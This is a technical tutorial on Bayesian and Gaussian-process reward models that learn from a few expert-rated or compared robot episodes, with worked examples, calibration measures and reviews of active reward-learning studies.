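# Bayesian and Gaussian-process reward models for small labeled episode sets

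## A few scored episodes and many unscored ones

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot arm or a game-playing program, to follow a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. A video game supplies the reward automatically. Nobody has a formula for how well a robot stacked dishes, but a person watching the recording can usually tell. Researchers therefore collect judgments from people and fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the score an expert would give to a single step or to an episode (one complete run of the agent, recorded as a sequence of states and actions). Bayesian reward models, including those built on Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions), predict a range of plausible scores and the probability of each. This range matters most when the expert has judged only a few episodes.

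A robot arm that puts cups on a rack might have logs of 100,000 unrated episodes, each lasting 20 seconds at ten steps a second, and 50 more episodes that an expert has rated from 0 to 10. The goal is to train a policy on all of them. If a rating takes a minute, the expert spent less than an hour on the 50 episodes but would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to rate the rest. The reward model has to supply the 100,000 missing scores, or 20 million if the training algorithm needs a reward at every step.

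The numbers are invented but realistic. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people annotate between 585 and 1,201 episodes per task and used the resulting reward models to score stores of roughly 37,000 real-robot episodes. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, used only 16 to 47 episodes with step-by-step labels per task, for datasets of about 8,000 episodes from a simulated arm. Unlabeled data has since become much more plentiful. The dataset for *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, has over a million episodes, some of them failures without labels.

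### From labels to a policy

The expert labels some episodes, an algorithm fits a reward model to the labels, and the model scores every recorded episode. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data alone, then turns the scored recordings into a policy. The offline algorithm uses the state, action, predicted reward and next state at each recorded step to estimate how much total reward follows from the action. It then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates. Most such algorithms also keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because estimates for actions the robot never tried are little better than guesses.

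Errors in the predicted rewards pass into the policy. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, derive a bound that shows how. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy, with later rewards shrunk by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the learned one. With high probability,

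$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Gamma_{\text{off}}+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}.$$

The term $\Gamma_{\text{off}}$ depends only on the recordings, so labeling more episodes does not shrink it. In the other term, $\sigma(s,a)$ is the reward model's uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$, $\alpha$ sets the width of the confidence interval, and the average is over $d^*$, the states and actions that the best policy visits. Uncertainty about clumsy behavior that the best policy never shows therefore does not increase this term. The proof assumes that rewards and state changes are linear in known features, which is only roughly true of a real robot.

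Zhang and colleagues chose which states to label by combining uncertainty with an estimate of which states lead to high reward. They reached 95% of the return obtained with full reward information after labeling 0.15% to 0.71% of the states in three control tasks, and 3.17% in a fourth. In a maze dataset of two million steps, 0.2% is about 4,000 labels, each an exact reward from the simulator, so learning from fifty human ratings is much harder.

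How accurate the reward model must be depends on the algorithm that uses it. Konyushkova and colleagues trained two offline algorithms on the same learned rewards. Critic-regularized regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated value, performed nearly as well as it did with true rewards. D4PG, which optimizes its actions directly against the value estimate, failed completely, although Cabi and colleagues got working robot policies from a similar algorithm with hundreds of annotated episodes per task. Greater accuracy generally helps. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83, on three manipulation tasks, between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of the policy trained with it.

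A good policy can be weak evidence for a good reward model. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in standard offline datasets with the dataset's average. On one simulated running task, the resulting policy scored 3,984, against 4,096 with the true rewards, because the recorded behavior was good enough to imitate. On a small maze with recordings of aimless navigation, the same replacement cut the score from 104 to 57. Policy scores can distinguish between reward models only on tasks like the maze, where imitating the recordings is not enough.

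### Kinds of label

An expert can give an episode a numerical rating, mark it as a success or a failure, or choose the better of two episodes. Each kind of label needs its own assumption about how the expert's answer arises from an underlying score. Let $R(\tau)$ be the return of episode $\tau$, the sum of its step rewards. A common assumption for ratings is $y=R(\tau)+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. For success marks, the probability of "success" can be a logistic function of $R(\tau)$, rising smoothly from 0 to 1. For choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model:

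$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_A)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_A)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(\tau_A)-R(\tau_B))}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "the expert prefers", and $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better episode. With $\beta=1$, the expert has a 73% chance of picking the better episode if its return is one point higher, and a 95% chance if it is three points higher. With $\beta=0$, the expert picks at random. Only the difference between the returns enters the formula, so adding ten points to every episode's return leaves these probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank the cup-stacking episodes but can't determine where zero lies on the return scale.

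Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. A success mark has the same limit, while a rating from 0 to 10 could carry up to 3.5 bits. In practice a rating carries less, because people use scales differently. In Cabi and colleagues' study, annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others but not on the overall level of the scores, so the team trained its reward model on rankings within episodes and discarded the raw values.

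Choosing between episode scores and comparisons hardly affects the rest of the pipeline. In the offline algorithm of *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), switching from scores to comparisons changes only the reward fit, from squared-error regression to logistic regression.

Labels also differ in how finely they divide an episode. A success label on a whole episode doesn't show when the success happened. Konyushkova and colleagues found that they didn't need step labels with 200 to 300 successful episodes, but that step labels helped with 20 to 50. Their labels came from the simulator's true rewards, so the figures don't account for human labeling error.

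### Many reward functions fit the same labels

Bayes' rule turns labels into a probability distribution over reward functions. For a reward function $r$ and a set of labels $D$,

$$p(r\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid r)\,p(r)}{p(D)}.$$

The prior $p(r)$ describes how plausible each reward function is before any labels arrive. The likelihood $p(D\mid r)$ is the probability of the expert's answers if $r$ were the true reward. When the labels are independent, it is a product of one factor per label, taken from the formulas above. The denominator $p(D)$, the marginal likelihood, averages the likelihood over the prior. The result is the posterior $p(r\mid D)$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends this approach to every kind of human feedback by treating each piece as another observation about the reward.

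Suppose only two reward functions are plausible for the cup-stacking arm, and they start out equally likely. The first gives 10 points if a cup ends up on the rack, and the second gives 10 points if the gripper ends up above the rack. In all 50 rated episodes, either both events happened or neither did, because the arm moved to the rack only when it had a cup to put down. The ratings are therefore equally likely under both functions, and each function keeps a posterior probability of one half. If the arm drops the cup on the floor in an unrated episode and ends up hovering over the empty rack, the first function gives the episode 0 points and the second gives it 10. The posterior mean and standard deviation of its reward are both 5.

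An ordinary fit returns only one of the two functions, and which one may depend on the network's random starting weights. If it is the wrong one, every hovering episode among the 100,000 gets the maximum score and the policy learns to hover. Cabi and colleagues had this problem with their robots and called it "delusions". Their early reward models gave high rewards to undesired behavior, and the policies exploited the error. They fixed it by annotating some of these episodes and retraining, usually two or three times per task.

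Training a real reward model means choosing among many more than two candidates. If the score is a weighted sum of 200 features of the episode, 50 ratings give 50 equations for 200 unknown weights. The weights that fit the ratings exactly, if any exist, form a space of at least 150 dimensions. If an unrated episode's features are not a linear combination of the rated episodes' features, the model can give it any score without fitting the ratings any worse. A training procedure that prefers small weights will still settle on one set of weights, but it chooses among the equally good fits by that preference, not by anything the expert provided.

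A posterior keeps the reward functions that remain plausible, so it can be used to estimate how badly a policy might do under them. This is not possible with a single fitted function. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compute lower bounds on a policy's performance this way in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

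The doubt about the hovering episode is epistemic uncertainty: more labels would remove it. If the expert's ratings scatter by about one point and the expert gives that episode a 0, the function that predicted 10 is practically ruled out. Label noise is different. The expert may give the same episode a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Friday, and no number of further ratings will make the next one exactly predictable. For a Gaussian rating of a new episode $\tau_*$ the two add up:

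$$\operatorname{Var}(y_*\mid D)=\operatorname{Var}(R(\tau_*)\mid D)+\sigma_n^2 .$$

When an expert compares two episodes, a predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that every plausible reward function rates them as equal, or that half of the functions strongly favor one episode and half the other. Zhou and Biyik distinguish these cases by a query's expected information gain, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all functions give 0.5, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and asking the expert would waste their time. If half give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the gain is about 0.92 bits.

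An ensemble estimates uncertainty without computing a posterior. It is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights and sometimes on different resamples of the labels. The mean of their predictions is the score, and their standard deviation is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, as in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model rewards.

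Epistemic uncertainty has three main uses in the pipeline:

- **Choosing what to label next:** the expert sees the episodes or pairs on which the plausible reward functions disagree most.
- **Discounting doubtful scores:** Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each predicted reward before training the policy, which would take the hovering episode from 5 down toward 0.
- **Deciding when to stop asking:** labeling can end once the remaining uncertainty is small next to the rating noise, a rule that Daniel, Viering and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning*, applied to a Gaussian-process model of robot-grasp ratings.

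### Checking the stated uncertainty

All three uses fail if the stated uncertainty is wrong. A model is calibrated when its probabilities and intervals match observed frequencies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions at 0.7, which are calibrated if seven turn out correct. Four measures of calibration are in common use, all computed on labels held out from fitting.

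| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Group predictions by stated probability; average the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size | Ten comparisons predicted at 0.9, seven correct: error 0.2 |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1) | A prediction of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens, 0.49 if not |
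| Held-out log-likelihood | Mean logarithm of the probability given to the actual label | Probability 0.7 gives −0.36; probability 0.01 gives −4.6 |
| Interval coverage | Share of held-out ratings inside the stated interval | 90% intervals that contain 45 of 50 ratings are calibrated |

Lower calibration error, lower Brier scores and higher log-likelihood are better, and coverage should match the stated level. When the held-out targets are ratings, prediction intervals must account for label noise as well as epistemic uncertainty, or they will be too narrow.

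Calibration error alone can make a useless model look good. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model can score a perfect zero by returning the dataset average for every input. For example, if the first episode wins half of all comparisons, a model that always predicts 0.5 has zero calibration error. It still does poorly on Brier score (0.25) and log-likelihood (−0.69), because both also reward telling good episodes from bad ones. However, Lane notes that one confident mistake can dominate the average log-likelihood, and the mistake may be the annotator's rather than the model's.

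With only 50 labels, the held-out set is also small. If it contains ten rated episodes, a model with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will still cover seven or fewer of them about 7% of the time, so 70% coverage is weak evidence of miscalibration. Measures that sort predictions into bins are least reliable, because each bin holds only a few labels. Lane recommends reporting the square root of the Brier score alongside these measures when samples are small.

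## Gaussian-process regression on episode scores

When the labels are numerical ratings with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian process gives the exact posterior over reward functions in two short formulas. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, *Regression*, a chapter of their 2006 textbook). For a reward model, the input is a vector $x$ of features of an episode, such as where the cup ended up, and $f(x)$ is the score the expert would give that episode if ratings had no noise.

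Two functions specify the process. The mean function $m(x)$ is the score to expect before any ratings arrive, and most users set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the prior covariance between the scores of two episodes, so it determines how far a rating of one informs the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

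The variance $s^2$ sets how widely scores spread around the mean. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly how much the features must change before the score can change much. Episodes whose features are much closer than $\ell$ have nearly the same score, and episodes several $\ell$ apart have nearly independent scores. The rest of the mathematics is the same for other kernels, including some that need no hand-made features.

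Suppose the expert has rated $n$ episodes with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and the vector $\mathbf y$ holds the ratings, each equal to $f(x_i)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. With a zero mean function, the ratings and the unknown score $f_*=f(x_*)$ of an unrated episode have the joint distribution

$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf y\\ f_*\end{bmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mathbf 0,\;\begin{bmatrix}K+\sigma_n^2 I & \mathbf k_*\\ \mathbf k_*^\top & k(x_*,x_*)\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

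Here $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mathbf k_*$ is the column of covariances $k(x_i,x_*)$ between the new episode and the rated ones. Conditioning on the ratings leaves a Gaussian for $f_*$ with mean and variance

$$\mu(x_*)=\mathbf k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad \sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf k_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

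The mean is a weighted sum of the kernel values $k(x_i,x_*)$ over the rated episodes, where the weight for episode $i$ is the $i$-th entry of $(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y$. Ratings can only reduce the variance from its prior value. This variance covers only epistemic uncertainty and excludes the label noise $\sigma_n^2$.

### Two rated episodes, worked by hand

Take a single feature, the distance between the cup's final position and its slot on the rack, in units of 10 cm. Let $s^2=1$, $\ell=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.1$. The expert has given +1 to an episode at distance 0 and −1 to an episode at distance 2. The prior covariance between their scores is $e^{-2}=0.135$, so

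$$K+\sigma_n^2I=\begin{bmatrix}1.1&0.135\\0.135&1.1\end{bmatrix},\qquad (K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}0.923&-0.114\\-0.114&0.923\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the inverse by the ratings gives weights of 1.037 and −1.037. For an unrated episode at distance 1 from both rated episodes, both kernel values are $e^{-1/2}=0.607$, so the two contributions cancel and the mean is 0. The variance is $1-0.607^2\times(0.923+0.923-0.114-0.114)=0.40$. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below. The last column uses a rating of +5 in place of −1.

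| Distance | Mean | Variance | Mean if the second rating were +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 2.95 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 0.09 | 4.55 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At distance 6 the prediction has returned to the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, as if the expert had rated nothing. This reflects the uncertainty but can produce bad rewards. A cup dropped 60 cm from the rack gets a mean score of 0, better than the −0.90 for a cup dropped 20 cm away. The farther cup still scores higher after subtracting one standard deviation from each mean (−1.0 against −1.2), but subtracting two corrects the order (−2.0 against −1.5). A lower prior mean would also help.

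The variance column holds for both sets of ratings because $\mathbf y$ doesn't appear in the variance formula. With fixed kernel settings, the variance depends on where the labels lie but not on their values. A rating of +5 is nearly five standard deviations from this prior's prediction, which should cast doubt on the whole model, but it raises the mean at distance 1 to 2.95 and leaves the variance there at 0.40. A surprising rating can widen the uncertainty only if someone refits the kernel settings to the new data.

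Garnett's textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* gives a formula for the effect of one label. If the rating and an unrated episode's score have prior correlation $\rho$, the rating multiplies the standard deviation of that score by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 44% of the standard deviation, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87%, so labels help mostly with similar episodes. Before asking the expert for any ratings, one can calculate how much rating each episode would reduce the variance of all the others, which makes labeling easy to plan.

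"Neighborhood" here means closeness in the chosen features. If the only feature were the gripper's final position, an episode that ended with the arm over the rack but no cup would be close to the successful episodes. The model would give it a high score and a small variance, and neither formula would reveal the mistake.

### Learning to grasp from a handful of ratings

Daniel and colleagues used these formulas in 2014 to train a robot hand while asking an expert for as few ratings as possible. They assumed that the reward depends on a few hand-chosen "outcome" features of an episode rather than the whole recording, and fitted a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel from outcomes to ratings. The reward model and the policy then improve together:

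1. The robot runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. An acquisition function, a formula for how useful a rating would be, nominates one outcome from those the robot has already produced.
3. If the expert hasn't rated that outcome and the model is uncertain enough about it, the robot repeats the episode, the expert rates it, and step 2 starts again with the updated model. Otherwise the questions stop.
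4. The posterior mean supplies a reward for every episode in the batch.
5. Relative entropy policy search, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update, computes the next policy from those rewards.

The limit in step 5 keeps new episodes close to rated ones, where the reward model is accurate. "Uncertain enough" in step 3 means

$$\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_n}>\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that the user sets. In the cup example $\sigma_n$ is 0.32, and the ratio is about 0.95 at distance 0, 2.0 at distance 1 and 3.2 at distance 6. With $\lambda=3$, the value for the real robot, only the episode at distance 6 would justify a question.

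Anyone reusing the rule should retune $\lambda$. The algorithm listing divides by the noise variance instead of its square root, which would make the threshold depend on the rating scale. The paper's 2015 extension also adds the noise variance to $\sigma^2(x)$, so the ratio never falls below 1 and reaches a threshold of 1.1 when the epistemic standard deviation is only 0.46 times the noise standard deviation.

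In simulation, Daniel and colleagues tested the rule on a five-joint arm reaching for a target. A program that returned the true reward plus noise stood in for the expert. Performance held steady for $\lambda$ up to 1.3. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 halved the number of questions but moderately reduced performance, and results deteriorated at values of 2 and above. Probability of improvement, an acquisition function that ranks outcomes by their chance of beating the best rated one so far, saved the most questions, but its final policies were slightly worse than those from the alternatives.

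The same arm experiment shows why the outcome features matter. The policy had 100 parameters, but the reward model took only five inputs, the joint angles. When the team instead fitted a Gaussian process mapping the 100 policy parameters directly to the reward, the search found no good solution within 50 ratings.

The real experiment used a five-fingered hand with 15 joints on a robot arm. The robot had no camera, and the features were fingertip forces. The object was a small cardboard box holding 350 grams of metal, and the expert rated grasps from −1,000 to 1,000. Each trial had ten batches of 15 episodes. In all three trials, the hand learned to lift the box and keep its orientation. The expert rated only 6, 12 and 27 of the 150 episodes in the respective trials.

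An accident led to the 27 ratings. After about 80 episodes a thumb joint broke, and the grasp that had earned good ratings stopped working. The hand tried other grasps, whose fingertip forces were far from any the expert had rated. The variance there was high, so the robot requested more ratings and eventually found a grasp that worked with the damaged thumb. The variance depends only on where an episode lies in feature space, which helped here because the damage also changed the features.

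For comparison, the team wrote a reward by hand that used the same features and aimed for a certain total force. With this reward, the robot learned to pick up the box reliably in two trials and succeeded in ten of the last 15 grasps in the third, but it didn't keep the box's orientation. The expert could recognize a good orientation in seconds, but it is hard to express as a formula over fingertip forces.

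The learned reward also transferred to a second object, a wooden pestle 18 cm long. The robot started with the six ratings from the first box trial and could request no more. It still learned to grasp the pestle reliably, even though this required different joint positions, because a good grasp produces similar fingertip forces on both objects. The team ran this test only once.

In the 2015 extension, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, replaced the threshold on reward uncertainty with one on the policy. Their "expected policy divergence" imagines a rating for an outcome, updates the reward model and the policy, and measures how far the result lies from the policy the robot would have learned without that rating. With $\tilde\pi$ for the policy without the new rating and $\pi^*$ for the policy with it,

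$$\mathrm{EPD}(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x,D)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The robot asks only if this exceeds a set value. Two imagined ratings per outcome, one above the predicted mean and one below, are enough for a usable estimate. A rating exactly at the mean would leave every other prediction where it was.

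On the simulated arm, the new rule earned as much reward as probability of improvement with fewer questions, and the questions stopped once the policy had settled at around episode 400. On a simulated pendulum, it needed less than half as many questions. A real robot learned to swing up a pendulum in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings. The researchers acted as the experts in the real-robot experiments and knew what the features measured, so an outside expert might need more ratings. Even so, six to 27 ratings are few enough to suggest that fifty would be more than enough, provided that a handful of features capture what the expert cares about.

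### Comparisons instead of ratings

Ratings require the expert to keep to one scale, and comparisons don't. To handle comparisons, Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assumed that the expert perceives each score with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_c^2$ and picks the episode that seems better. The difference between two such noise terms has variance $2\sigma_c^2$, so

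$$P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B\mid f)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x_A)-f(x_B)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_c}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This "probit" curve has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model.

A rating multiplies the Gaussian prior by the exponential of a quadratic function of the scores, so the posterior is still Gaussian. A comparison that prefers episode A to episode B multiplies the prior by a factor close to 1 where A's score is well above B's and close to 0 where it is well below. With comparisons, the posterior is proportional to the prior times one such factor per comparison, and it is no longer Gaussian.

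If the scores of two episodes, A and B, have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, $\sigma_c^2=1/2$, and the expert prefers A, then the posterior for the difference $d=f(x_A)-f(x_B)$ is proportional to $e^{-d^2/4}\,\Phi(d)$. It peaks at 0.77, but its mean is 0.92 because the right tail is longer.

Chu and Ghahramani used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered on its peak. Finding the peak is a convex problem, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a lower local peak. In the two-episode example, the approximation gives a 23% probability that B is really better, compared with the exact value of 20%.

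The gap can be much larger with more data. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) proved that the exact posterior under this likelihood is a skew Gaussian process, which generalizes the Gaussian process to allow lopsided distributions. It concluded that the Laplace approximation is usually very poor, and it showed how to sample from the exact posterior. A comparison acts like a rating of the difference between two episodes, except that only the rating's sign is visible. The sampler draws plausible values for these hidden ratings, with signs that match the comparisons, and then applies ordinary Gaussian conditioning to each draw.

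In their experiments, which searched for a single best option, the exact method found preferred options faster than the Laplace version and took less computing time. The experiments don't measure how much the Laplace approximation harms the scores of a large set of episodes. The exact method also suits small label sets because it can use success marks and comparisons together. It treats a success mark as the sign of one noisy score and a comparison as the sign of the difference between two.

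Unlike ratings, comparisons make the variance depend on the answers. If the expert in the two-episode example compares the pair twice and prefers A both times, the Laplace approximation gives $d$ a variance of 0.83. If the second answer contradicts the first, the variance is only 0.56. Two answers for A show that A is better but not by how much, while a split suggests that the scores are close. Contradictory answers therefore give a narrower posterior than consistent ones, even when the expert was just careless.

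To predict a new comparison, Chu and Ghahramani combine the noise with the uncertainty about both scores:

$$P(\tau_A\succ\tau_B\mid D)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{2\sigma_c^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}}}\right).$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the posterior means, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ the posterior variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ the posterior covariance. If the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c^2=1/2$, the probability is 84% when the scores are certain and 69% when their difference has variance 3. The covariance matters because two similar episodes can both have uncertain scores while the difference between those scores is well known. A model that stores only a mean and variance for each episode loses the covariance.

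All of this assumes that one hidden score ranks every episode. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops that assumption, so its model can represent an expert who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers experts who can't tell close options apart or who weigh several conflicting scores. But standard reinforcement learning needs a single number per step or episode, so the output of these models would have to be reduced to one score before it could be used to train a policy.

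*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) uses a similar likelihood for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from an expert's demonstrated actions rather than from judgments of episodes.

### Gaussian processes against linear rewards

Earlier methods for choosing which comparisons to request mostly used a linear reward, a weighted sum of hand-designed features. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested whether a Gaussian process on the same features does better. They used the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation, and requested a comparison of the pair of episodes with the highest expected information gain.

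Since comparisons can't fix the zero of the reward scale, they set the score of an arbitrary reference point $\bar x$ to 0. With a squared-exponential kernel $k$ of unit variance, this amounts to using the kernel

$$k'(x,x')=k(x,x')-k(x,\bar x)\,k(\bar x,x').$$

This is the posterior covariance after a noise-free rating of 0 at $\bar x$, so imposing the constraint only requires changing the kernel. As a result, the variance is artificially small near the reference point. It describes uncertainty about a score relative to that point, not about absolute quality.

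The simulations covered a driving task with four features and a throwing task with two. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues later added a swimming robot task with ten features in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023). A program answered up to 200 comparisons according to a hidden reward that was either linear or quadratic in the features. When the reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted held-out comparisons better than the linear model on all three tasks. When the reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, as expected. The Gaussian process caught up on the two smaller tasks but was still behind on the ten-feature task after 200 comparisons. Each result comes from five runs.

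They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9, then answered 50 comparisons between shots, 15 for each of three methods and five for testing. The reward models took only the speed and angle of a shot as input. Finally, the robot played the shot that each method predicted to be best, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

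| Method, after 15 comparisons | Accuracy on test comparisons | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The ± figures are standard errors, and the first row's advantage over each of the others is statistically significant (p < 0.05). Much of the gap to the linear model comes from the design of the game. A linear function of speed and angle has its maximum at an extreme of the allowed range, so it cannot single out a target in the middle. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model could have represented these preferences if it had been given the distance to each target as a feature. The Gaussian process learned a usable reward from 15 answers without anyone having to design such features.

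The random-question row is a fairer test of the uncertainty estimates because it uses the same model and the same number of answers. Choosing questions by information gain raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74. The model also learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones in the simulations, but the researchers note that this depends on the test set. Most simulated episodes came from random actions and showed uninteresting behavior, such as a car edging back and forth, so the researchers tested on a deliberately varied selection. Random questions could have looked just as good on a test set full of uninteresting episodes, since those are the episodes they mostly ask about.

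Learning the whole reward function also wastes questions if the goal is only to find the best behavior. The 2023 paper tests a variant in which every pair includes the episode with the highest current posterior mean. On the driving task, the variant found good episodes sooner, but the original method overtook it after more comparisons, probably because the variant undersampled regions where it had underestimated the reward. On the swimming task, the variant stayed ahead for all 200 comparisons. It took 0.12 seconds to choose a question from 1,000 episodes, while the original took more than 80 seconds. The original is better for scoring a whole archive of episodes, because the variant was poor at predicting comparisons in general.

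Both versions of the method need a short list of features. According to Bıyık and colleagues, the full recording of states and actions often has too many dimensions to be a realistic input.

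## Kernels that compare whole episodes

A Gaussian process needs only the covariance between the scores of any two episodes, so it does not need a short list of features if a kernel can compare the recordings directly. Comparing recordings is harder than comparing feature vectors because step 80 of one episode may not correspond to step 80 of another. For example, one cup-stacking episode may last 12 seconds and another 20, and the arm may pause in one of them. The kernel has to specify which of these differences matter to the expert.

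### What makes a kernel valid

Many plausible similarity measures can't serve as kernels. A kernel must be positive semidefinite, which *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) defines as follows: for any inputs $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ and any real weights $c_1,\dots,c_N$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^N c_ic_j\,k(\tau_i,\tau_j)\ge 0.$$

In a Gaussian process, the left side is the prior variance of the weighted sum $\sum_i c_if(\tau_i)$, and a variance can't be negative.

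Suppose a similarity measure gives 0.9 for episodes A and B, 0.9 for B and C, 0 for A and C, and 1 for any episode with itself. If the expert has rated A and C with noise variance 0.1, the posterior formula gives B a variance of $1-(0.9^2+0.9^2)/1.1=-0.47$. B therefore has no standard deviation to subtract from its score or to use in deciding whether to ask the expert about it. Checking the matrix for the two rated episodes doesn't reveal the fault, which appears only when B is included. Some users repair a faulty matrix by adding a constant to its diagonal, but this has the same effect as assuming noisier labels, and the variances of unrated episodes can still be negative.

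A valid kernel is always an inner product of feature vectors, possibly infinitely long ones. Sums and products of valid kernels are also valid.

Validity doesn't make a kernel suitable for a particular expert. Three judgments about the cup-stacking arm make a useful test:

- **Final state:** the episode succeeds if the cup is on the rack at the end.
- **Forbidden contact:** the episode fails if the arm touches a wine glass at any moment, however briefly.
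- **Fixed order:** the arm must rinse the cup before racking it.

For two episodes that the expert would score differently, the prior variance of the score difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(f(A)-f(B)\big)=k(A,A)+k(B,B)-2k(A,B).$$

If the prior variance of the score difference between episodes A and B is zero, the model gives them the same score no matter how many ratings it receives, so the kernel can't express the judgment that one is better. If the variance is tiny compared with the label noise, the kernel can express that judgment, but the model won't learn it from 50 ratings.

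### Summary features and visited states

The simplest episode kernel, which Daniel and colleagues used for robot grasping, applies an ordinary kernel $k_0$ to a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of $q$ features: $k(\tau,\tau')=k_0(\phi(\tau),\phi(\tau'))$. It assumes that nothing outside those features affects the expert's judgment. If the only feature is the cup's final position, the kernel can represent the final-state judgment but neither of the others. Adding the peak force on the glass and a flag for the correct order would let it represent all three, but only if someone knows these rules in advance.

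Good features also reduce the number of labels needed. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several ways of turning an episode into a vector, including one that keeps only the final state. Learning from comparisons was faster when the vector approximated the true reward more closely. The comparisons came from the simulator's reward, so the researchers could design vectors to match it, which is harder when a human expert supplies the comparisons.

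A second family needs no hand-made summary. It compares the states that two episodes visit, using a kernel $\kappa$ on single states:

$$k(\tau,\tau')=\frac{1}{TT'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T'}\kappa(s_t,s'_{t'}).$$

This is the inner product of the two episodes' mean embeddings, where a mean embedding is the average feature vector of the visited states. The kernel assumes that the expert scores each state separately and averages the results. (Without the division by $TT'$ it becomes the sum kernel, which is the basis for inferring step rewards.)

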